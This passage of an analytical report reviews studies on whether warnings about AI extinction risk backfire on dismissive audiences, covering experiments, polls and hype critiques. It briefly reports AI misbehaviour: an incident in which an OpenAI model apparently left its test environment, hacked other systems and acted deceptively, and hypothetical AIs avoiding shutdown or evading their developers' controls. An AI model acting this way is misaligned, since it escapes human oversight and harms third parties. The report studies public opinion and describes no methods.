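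Participants rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among people who read the fear article, 9% answered 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to answer 1.

People who call the risk extremely low are close to what this report means by dismissive respondents. Roniger did not identify them before they read anything, but random assignment still lets us infer something about them. Suppose 15 of every 100 people in the control group answered 1. Then about 15 of every 100 people in the fear group would also have answered 1 if they had not read the article. After reading it, only 5 did, so at least 10 of those 15 must have given a higher answer because of the article.

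The figure of 15 is invented, but the conclusion depends only on the ratio between the groups. Among people who would otherwise have answered 1,

share who moved up ≥ 1 − (share answering 1 after the article ÷ share answering 1 without it) = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

Of the people who would otherwise have answered 1, at least two thirds appear to have moved up the scale because of the fear article. If it had mainly hardened sceptical readers, more people should have answered 1 in the fear group than in the control group. Chance is an unlikely explanation. With about 300 people in each group, a 7% share in the control group would mean that about 21 people answered 1, compared with 7 in the fear group. A 16% share would mean about 48 in the control group and 16 in the fear group.

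The same result still leaves room for hardening in some individuals. Both columns below are consistent with a fall from 15 to 5.

| Per 100 readers of the fear article | Nobody hardens | Some people harden |
|---|---|---|
| Would have answered 1 but answer higher | 10 | 14 |
| Would have answered 1 and still do | 5 | 1 |
| Would have answered higher but answer 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total answering 1 | 5 | 5 |

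In the second column, the article pushes four people down to 1, the bottom of the scale, while fourteen others move up from it. Comparing the totals can't distinguish the two columns. It also can't show whether the people who still answered 1 had become surer of their view, because the scale has no lower answer.

A move up the scale also doesn't mean that someone now takes the risk seriously. The insurance clerk might go from "extremely low" to the next answer up and still think the newspaper had believed a sales pitch. Participants may have guessed the study's purpose. They also answered straight after reading, so the effect may not have lasted.

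Roniger asked readers to interpret her results with caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she thought she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter on her summary pointed out that she used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles might explain why one worked better than another. That objection matters less when comparing the fear article with the control group.

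Readers found the fear article less credible than the hopeful one, and Roniger's analysis suggested that this reduced its effect, but it still raised perceived risk more than the other two articles. Doubts about credibility may matter more for people who already think the subject is hype.

In the climate experiments, most reversals were in support for policies, so Roniger's policy questions are also relevant. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, perhaps because its readers thought regulation would work better, but the differences between the three articles could have been due to chance. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development rose most after the fear article. People who read the fear article or the hopeful one were also slightly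 more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risk. So on average, the fear article did not make people less willing to engage with the subject. Roniger doesn't say in the summary whether this was also true of the people who rated the risk lowest.

### Asking the same people before and after

Other researchers have asked people for their estimates before and after a warning, without a control group. These studies can show how many people's answers fell, but not how many would have fallen anyway.

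An early survey also shows how the way results are counted can hide a backfire. In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50. Each group read a news article or watched a video about the danger from AI. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

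The Observatory counted a message as effective for a person if their estimate rose, and as having "no effect" if it stayed the same or fell. A group in which 20 people raised their estimates and 30 kept them would therefore get the same score as a group in which 20 raised them, 15 kept them and 15 lowered them.

The average doesn't settle the matter either, because it can rise even when most people's estimates fall. One person going from 10% to 40% outweighs thirty people who each go from 2% to just over 1%. A commenter on the Observatory's summary also said that the website the Observatory used to find participants attracted unusually liberal and educated people, so the sample may include few of the conservatives who dismiss the risk.

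A later poll did count the people who lowered their estimates of the risk. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the chance again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

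Much of the movement in readers' estimates, both up and down, was probably noise, so the arguments did not necessarily backfire on the 15% who lowered theirs. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The researchers introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling, and two of the real arguments did worse at raising estimates. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered an estimate of 26% to zero.

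AI Impacts found a clearer fall in its first, much smaller round, where each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 80 tries. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

Perhaps readers found the counterarguments more convincing than the warnings, which would be ordinary persuasion by the other side. The researchers also didn't randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, so the rounds may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a writer who includes sceptics' objections out of fairness may make the warning easier to resist. Nyhan and Reifler thought that people who resist a message have to come up with their own objections, but an article that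 lists objections provides them.

The argument that did worst at raising estimates was that experts put a substantial chance, such as 5%, on human extinction. Participants' first estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%. A commenter suggested that people had moved their answers towards the experts' figure. If so, the message could lower the average without irritating anyone, and it would have raised the clerk's estimate of 2%. The effect on a whole sample can therefore differ, even in direction, from the effect on dismissive people. AI Impacts did not report separate results for people whose first estimates were low.

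### An evening at Harvard

A warning given in person might work differently from a few paragraphs on a screen. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He presented the book's argument for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

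*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. After the event, 29 people gave a higher estimate, 6 gave a lower estimate and 54 gave the same estimate. The average rose from about 51% to 57%.

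Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that two people are far too few to show that the event backfired on experts. Those two may just have been persuaded by one of the objections Kestin put to Soares, such as the idea that language models understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The experts had also arrived with estimates similar to everyone else's, so their responses don't show how people who dismiss the risk would react.

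The survey asked people for their estimates beforehand, and these did not significantly predict whose answers changed. That is weak evidence that people with low estimates were no more resistant than others. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and only 43% put the risk below 40% beforehand. Few of them can have been like the clerk. The survey also could not have recorded a fall from 2% to 1%, because its lowest answer was "Under 5%".

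The event also made people more confident in their answers. On a five-point scale, 31 people became more confident and 7 became less so, and the average rose from 2.72 to 3.02. Kestin and Soares note that confidence increased even among people whose estimates stayed the same. If someone kept an estimate under 5% but became surer of it, their view would have hardened, and the main result wouldn't show it. The paper doesn't report confidence separately for people who started low.

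The study has other weaknesses. It had no control group, and 40 people filled in only the first survey. If any of them left because the talk annoyed them, their reactions are missing. Those who completed both surveys may have felt pressure to report more concern after an hour with a persuasive speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Soares had an interest in the outcome, since he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The rise may still be real, but an independent team with a control group could measure it better.

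### Sceptics who argued for eight weeks

Only one of these studies, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited people because they doubted the risk. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people who were worried about AI. In an earlier forecasting tournament, each sceptic had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and two were experts in relevant fields.

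The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, reading the case for concern, making forecasts and arguing with the other side online and in video calls. Most also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. A sixth sceptic's forecast rose only because they had mistyped their initial one.

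The average moved the other way, from 0.54% to 0.46%. It depends mostly on the least sceptical members of the group, whose forecasts were as high as 3% at the start and 2% at the end. The lowest forecast rose from one in a billion to one in a million, which may reflect the typing error, but this had almost no effect on the average. With eleven people, none of these changes shows a general movement in either direction.

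The four lower forecasts don't show that the arguments backfired, because there was no comparison group of similar sceptics who weren't given the arguments. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had just come out, and governments were beginning to respond. Several participants said that these events, not the discussions, had changed their forecasts. Among the worried participants, for example, the median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of new policy responses.

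Even so, this is some evidence against the idea that sceptics become more dismissive whenever someone argues with them. If each encounter with the case for concern had that effect, even slightly, 80 hours of it should have clearly lowered their estimates of the risk.

These sceptics were unusual, though. The researchers chose people who were good at explaining their reasoning and willing to cooperate, and moderators stepped in when a discussion became combative. Some of the sceptics didn't regard the fear of AI as hype. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People who enjoy weighing arguments for weeks are probably less prone to reactance than the clerk, who thinks someone is trying to sell her something.

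Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain why the sceptics changed so little. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They said they would be moved more by demonstrations, such as a test in which an AI system copied itself and avoided being shut down. Conservatives in focus groups run by Engagious in 2026 similarly found a real incident more persuasive than warnings from company leaders.

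Their forecasts also depended heavily on the question. The same sceptics gave a median chance of 1% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. They gave about a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or a steep fall in population or well-being. Researchers who asked only about extinction this century would class these sceptics as dismissive, and might miss a warning's effect on their views of slower or less severe disasters.

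People who keep the same estimate after a warning may have rejected it for considered reasons rather than out of defensiveness. In the comments under *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader argued that anyone who expects a break with history has to offer a longer argument than someone who expects continuity. Another agreed that this was probably why the worried side relied on longer arguments, but replied that an argument that fails to move people with a good record of prediction is probably not strong enough. The forecasts alone can't settle whether the sceptics were right, but the question of backfire doesn't depend on that.

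### What rankings and self-reports can show

Some studies that seem to show that extinction warnings fail, or that they succeed, did not measure a change in belief at all.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers wanted to find out what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. The messages about existential risk came last overall. They did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked the theme fourth of six.

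A ranking of this kind shows which messages people prefer, not whether each one raises concern about AI. If a message about jobs raised concern by 8 points and one about extinction raised it by 5, the extinction message would probably lose every comparison, even though it worked. If all the messages backfired, the least harmful might still come first.

The themes also concern different dangers. A parent who worries about a child's attachment to a chatbot need not think that AI could kill everyone, so a campaigner who switches to that subject is no longer making the original case. Trippenbach and colleagues say they intend the switch to build support for regulation. They also acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations, including that people avoid thoughts about death, apply to AI.

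In a small pilot study, Noah Wilson asked 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks and then say how it had affected their concern. It took them about three minutes on average, and 79% said they were more concerned. That figure may be too high, because people who were already worried may have reported how concerned they were instead of how much their concern had changed. The results don't distinguish those answers from real changes, because Wilson did not ask about concern beforehand or question anyone who had not read a text.

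Giving people more detail about AI risks may not raise or lower their concern much. *Study Report*, written by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes a study in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI in October 2025. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to see only a one-sentence definition of each problem. The others also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence, for instance, explained why an AI told to make as much money as possible might resist being stopped, and closed with the possible end of all life on Earth.

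People who read the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This figure averages concern about all 16 problems, most of which, such as plagiarism and scams, have nothing to do with catastrophe. Both groups read about the dangers, so the experiment tested the effect of extra detail rather than the effect of being warned at all.

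The Clearer Thinking researchers asked everyone about their general concern at the beginning and again at the end. Comparing the two groups' final answers among people who were unconcerned at first would show whether the extra detail irritated or persuaded them. Travis M. reports neither that comparison nor the overall change in concern.

### Studies that could come closer

Two recent studies have designs that could provide better evidence. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed participants about AI before and after they read an information packet. Most versions of the packet described either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or plainer terms. One version, called "Doomsday", warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. If enough participants dismissed the risk in the first survey, researchers could compare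 those who then read the Doomsday packet with those who read another version.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts each received one of four passages at random. Three were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing the malicious use of AI, didn't mention extinction. Experts who doubt the risk have probably heard the arguments many times, so their reactions may differ from those of people who have only read a few headlines.

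Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone can check whether their catastrophe headlines reduced the share of people who chose the lowest answer, as Roniger's fear article did. If that share fell in their much larger samples too, it would be harder to argue that warnings mostly make dismissive people more dismissive. If it rose along with the average, that would be the first good sign of a backfire among dismissive people.

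The table lists the completed tests and what each recorded about people's earlier beliefs.

| Study | Design | Prior belief measured? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Three randomised experiments with control groups; 10,800 people | No results by prior belief | Perceived capability for existential harm rose by 0.28 and 0.25 on a five-point scale; weaker evidence on a ten-point scale |
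| Roniger | Randomised experiment with a control group; 1,200 people | No | Fear article cut "extremely low" answers to a third of the control group's share |
| Travis M. | Randomised comparison of short and long descriptions; 403 people | General concern only; no results by first answer | Concern 0.14 points higher with more detail, not significant |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Eight weeks of discussion, no control group; 11 sceptics | Yes, all below 1% in an earlier tournament | Median from 0.10% to 0.12%; average from 0.54% to 0.46% |
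| Kestin and Soares | Before and after a public event, no control group; 89 people | Yes; it did not significantly predict who moved | 29 up, 6 down, 54 unchanged |
| AI Impacts | Before and after one argument, with a dummy argument; 500 people in the main round | Yes, but no results for low starters | 20% up, 15% down, 65% unchanged |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Before and after an article or video, no control group; 500 people | Yes, but falls counted with "no change" | Average from 13.5% to 20.3% |
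| Trippenbach and colleagues | Ranking of 18 messages; 1,063 people | No | Existential risk ranked last of six themes |
| Wilson | Self-reported change after one text; 100 people | No | 79% said they were more concerned |

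## Does it matter that dismissive people see the warnings as hype?

The insurance clerk thinks AI companies talk about extinction to make their software sound powerful. Landymore reports that in Politico's September 2026 poll, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were giving such warnings as a marketing stunt. Only 7% denied that AI might destroy humanity, so at least 19% suspected a stunt without denying the danger. The clerk distrusts the warnings and also thinks the danger is remote. Her distrust may be a good reason to ignore the warnings and, in some circumstances, even to lower her estimate of the danger.

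### The case that the warnings are hype

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are among the best-known critics of AI hype. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, describes a forum that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held in late 2023. Schumer began by asking his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill us all, and their answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think such figures come from fantasy rather than data. They call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the technology and distracts them from the harm it already does.

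One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a video of a thief.

Bender and Hanna argue that talk of extinction also helps the people who build AI, because "it makes them appear powerful". Their argument doesn't require anyone to lie, and they allow that some people who sell AI seem to believe their own marketing. In an interview with the Californian broadcaster KQED, they described enthusiasts and doomsayers as two sides of the same coin, presumably because both expect AI to become immensely powerful.

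They made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, first published in 2023. They complained that company research steers regulators towards imaginary dangers, and that AI executives who met President Joe Biden that summer made only "toothless" voluntary commitments. They also questioned the danger itself, arguing that language models produce fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason. If so, even sincere warnings could be wrong. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but Bender still argued in January 2026 that they have little in common with the thinking machines of science fiction, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

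The journal *Nature* took a similar position in a 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's claim that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. He writes that tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research, while AI companies flood the public with possible future risks. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) looks at an alarming story from OpenAI's published document on GPT-4's testing. OpenAI left out the prompts and human help behind the model's behaviour, and people repeated the story in awe, which the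 magazine calls "the best advertising money can't buy".

It is less clear that the warnings are profitable for AI companies. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) notes that they can help a company raise money by suggesting that only a few firms can build AI safely, but that they make a poor sales pitch to consumers. Only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively. Frightened voters may also demand regulation. The heads of several larger technology companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have mostly played down the danger, which would be odd if warning of it were an obvious way to sell AI.

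Some experimental evidence goes against the claim that warnings distract from AI's present harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment, headlines about catastrophe did not make people take AI's immediate harms less seriously. But Bender and Hanna worry mostly about regulators' attention, which an experiment on newspaper readers can't measure.

### Price's reply

Huw Price, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the editors of *Nature* applied the wrong standard of proof. The worse a possible disaster is, the smaller its probability has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors, for example, treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one would be much worse. Price doesn't try to show that AI will cause a catastrophe.

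Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven astronauts died. Price thinks people often attack the motives of those who warn them because they dislike the warning. He says decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

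Critics of AI hype would reply that a financial interest does bear on credibility. Price answers that leading academics, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, share the companies' concern. He also sees no need to choose between present and future harms, because good regulation of AI has to deal with both.

Price then takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could wipe out humanity. The clerk's estimate of 2% is 200,000 times higher. By Price's standard, she already has ample reason to want precautions, so a warning would only have to persuade her that 2% is a lot, without raising her estimate.

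This argument is less effective with someone who puts the risk at one in a billion. Price discusses the objection that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block any project by describing a terrible enough outcome. He replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But a reader who thinks those claims are marketing won't accept them as evidence, so Price would first have to persuade that reader to trust the experts.

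### Distrust and anger

Source discounting means giving a message little weight because the speaker seems biased or self-interested. It differs from reactance, which begins when a message seems to threaten someone's freedom. If the head of an AI company calmly says that AI could kill everyone, a reader may dismiss the warning because she thinks he would say that anyway. If a retired professor with nothing to sell orders her to stop using chatbots, she may get angry even though she trusts him. A different speaker could prevent the source discounting, and milder wording could prevent the reactance.

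Discounting should only shrink a message's effect on her beliefs towards zero, whereas reactance works against that effect and can push her beliefs the other way. Discounting alone can't make a message backfire, but it can leave an open-minded reader in the same position as the dismissive reader in the earlier example. If she gives the speaker only a fifth of the weight she would give someone she fully trusts, the argument's direct effect falls from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.05, which is too small to outweigh the reactance.

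People can also believe a speaker's warning while distrusting him in other respects. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026) showed respondents Elon Musk's statement that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads. His warnings persuaded many of them, but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

People outside the AI companies face suspicion too when they warn about the risk. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5% or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers objected that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement known for its concern about AI. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments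 against expecting extinction.

Another critic, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, objected that some questions told respondents to assume machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not all researchers expect. His objection would apply whoever had paid for the survey, so it isn't source discounting. A researcher who finds that dismissive people reject a warning therefore needs to ask whether they distrust the speaker, find fault with the evidence or both.

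People may distrust even a statement that seems to go against a company's interests. In June 2026, Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing advanced AI development. A writer for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called such announcements an attempt to "manufacture public trust".

### When it is reasonable not to move

Suppose the clerk thinks companies would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were hype. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate is

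(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8) = 0.018 ÷ 0.802 ≈ 2.2%.

In a survey, she would appear to have ignored the warning, even though she gave it exactly the weight that her view of the companies justifies. If she made a mistake, it is the figure of 0.8, rather than the closed-mindedness a campaigner might see in her.

She can also have good reason to lower her estimate. Suppose she hears the most respected advocate of the view that AI is dangerous, and his argument is weak. She would expect him to have a good argument if the danger were real, so she puts the chance of a weak one at 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is hype.

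| What the clerk hears | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it is hype | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from a company | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.2% |
| A weak argument from the best advocate | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0% |
| A strong argument from the best advocate | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.8% |

The weak argument has backfired in the full sense, without any anger or threat to her identity. But under the same assumptions, she must raise her estimate to almost 6% if the argument is strong. Before the talk, she sees about a 79% chance of a weak argument and a 21% chance of a strong one. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by those chances, is exactly the 2% she started with. Someone who would lower her estimate whatever the advocate said would not be following Bayes' rule.

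The reasoning also works only if the clerk judges the argument fairly. If she calls it weak only because she already doubts the conclusion, she is counting her doubt twice. If she reads a hurried summary in a newspaper, the weakness may be the reporter's fault, so it is little evidence against the danger. A poor article by an unknown writer should hardly lower her estimate of the risk, because people write bad articles about real dangers too.

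Sceptics also point to the actions of the people giving the warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority* (2023), a reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement, argued that the industry leaders who signed the statement should shut down their data centres at once if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development.

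If the clerk thinks people who believed in the danger would stop building AI, a warning from someone who keeps building it should be very weak evidence of the danger, or even evidence against it. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that a responsible company should build the most powerful AI, with strong safeguards, before less careful competitors do. A clerk who finds that plausible would expect a sincere company to warn about the danger and keep building.

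How speakers act is also better evidence of what they believe than of whether they are right. An executive might exaggerate a danger that turns out to be real, and a sincere researcher might be mistaken. Axios adds that companies test new models weeks before the public sees them, so their staff may know something the clerk doesn't. She has to weigh that possibility against their interest in impressing her.

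### What happens when a speaker loses credibility

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how much less persuasive a speaker becomes when discredited, using ChatGPT as the speaker and economics, not AI risk, as the subject. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that orthodox academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages about one such belief with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them truthfully.

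The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups before the conversation. One saw a blank screen, and another read that AI systems in general can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT had learned from material that favoured the party they opposed. The last group also read about links between that party and Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with one of its politicians. The table shows the average change in people's agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4.

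| What people saw first | Change in agreement | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | −1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT's training favours the other party | −0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | −0.86 | 28% |

The uncertainty range for the 28% figure is 16% to 40%. The general note about bias made almost no difference. In the group that read about Altman, 22.1% of people abandoned the mistaken belief entirely, compared with 34.4% of those who saw the blank screen. On average, people who had just learned to distrust the speaker still moved a long way towards the speaker's view.

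The loss may be larger than 28%, however. The researchers had chosen people who agreed at least moderately with a mistaken belief, so their agreement would probably have fallen a little even without a conversation. If that drift accounts for 0.3 points, for example, ChatGPT persuaded the first group by 0.90 points and the last by 0.56, a loss of 38%. The conversation would have backfired on the last group only if drift accounted for more than 0.86 points. The experiment can't measure the drift because everyone had a conversation.

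DiGiuseppe and Robison then examined the conversations to see how distrust had worked. If people simply discount a biased speaker, they should put less effort into replying. Instead, those who had read about Altman wrote more and argued more. Reactance consists of counterarguing and anger, and the researchers did not measure anger. Distrust may therefore provoke some of the same resistance as pressure, and discounting and reactance are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

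People who had read about Altman also trusted chatbots slightly less afterwards and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again.

The clerk suspects a commercial motive, has held the suspicion for some time and came to it herself. Any of these differences could make her discount a warning by more than the 28% found in this experiment. But that loss was no greater among strong party supporters or people who already distrusted chatbots.

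### Company leaders or a real incident

The political consultancy Engagious compared two ways of arguing that AI poses a catastrophic risk. It held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Participants listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about it from moment to moment.

The July script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which left conservatives unconvinced. For the August groups, Engagious dropped the three names and described the Hugging Face incident instead, in which an OpenAI model left its test environment, hacked other organisations' systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious judged that the account had a sizable persuasive effect, and that people no longer saw talk of future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

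Bayes' rule offers one explanation. A company that wanted to advertise its product could have issued the warnings whether or not the danger was real, but it could not so easily have arranged a break-in that harmed someone else. A listener also doesn't have to trust Altman to believe the incident happened. She might still doubt that it shows anything about extinction, since a model can leave a test environment without being able to threaten humanity.

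The focus groups can't show how much of the improvement came from the incident, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between July and August. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants had not found very compelling, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. In the new script, the speaker also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction or a Hollywood film. Listeners who were about to raise that objection may have been more receptive because the speaker raised it first.

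There was also no control group that heard neither version, and Engagious gave no figures for the change. The groups heard about jobs, data centres and harm to children before catastrophe, so the order of topics may have contributed to the change. A randomised experiment that varied only the reason given for concern could settle this fairly cheaply.

### Experts with other objections

A more trustworthy speaker would make little difference to some dismissive people. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

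| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

In the survey, the third statement was about "AGI", which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The first two shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts thought the risks were overstated but didn't dismiss them, since they also thought researchers should be concerned about them.

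None of the nine statements concerned the motives of the people giving warnings, so the survey can't show how many experts see the warnings as marketing. But an expert who thinks AI will remain a tool without goals has a reason to doubt the danger no matter who describes it, so replacing Altman with a professor wouldn't address that objection.

Field suspects that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Only 21% of the sample knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Familiarity may not cause even that much, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read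 about it, and about 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, who are both familiar with the arguments and worried.

The experts' concern rose slightly after they read their assigned passages, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the three warnings did not have clearly different effects from the magazine article. Only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the last part of the survey. With groups that small, Field could reliably detect only differences of more than 0.8 standard deviations, so the result is compatible with either moderate persuasion or a moderate backfire.

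Some of the experts' comments sounded like source discounting or irritation. One complained that a passage had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and the word "usual" suggests that this reader had heard too many such stories. Another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph, which is a specific objection that a better argument might answer.

### Repeated warnings and failed predictions

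In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post on X had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, began her article about the post with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". She thought such posts left the public anxious and unsure what to do. That is one reporter's impression, and she reads far more of these warnings than the clerk does.

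Repeated warnings give the clerk little reason to change her estimate in either direction. If ten independent observers each gave a warning that she considered 90% likely if the danger was real and 80% likely if it wasn't, her estimate would rise from 2% to about 6%. But ten warnings from companies with the same motive are hardly more evidence than one, so her estimate could reasonably stay near 2.2% after she read them all. A resignation like Coxon's might count as new evidence, because it involves sacrificing a job.

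Failed predictions could do more damage, depending on how confident they were. During the same week, the head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Suppose the clerk thinks there is a 50% chance that he knows what he is talking about, and treats his figure as exactly 10%. A decade without a catastrophe is 90% likely if he is right about the odds and practically certain if the danger is hype, so ten safe years should lower her confidence in him only from 50% to about 47%. If he had put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, her confidence should fall to about 9%.

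Some readers may remember a 10% forecast as "they said AI would kill us all." They will see ten years without a catastrophe as a failed prediction, and may also blame everyone else who warned of the danger. People who warn of extinction can't regain trust by being proved right, since nobody would survive. They can only build a record on smaller predictions, such as when AI systems will first evade their developers' controls.

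Public concern stayed steady between 2023 and 2026, which is only weak evidence against widespread fatigue. Impressive new systems may have raised concern while repeated warnings wore people out.

Companies can also lose trust when their hopeful predictions don't come true. Willison (2026) quotes Amodei admitting that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Amodei thought most people now found talk of curing cancer deceptive, and that only an actual cure would win back their trust. If he is right, the clerk may discount warnings partly because they come from companies whose promises she no longer believes.
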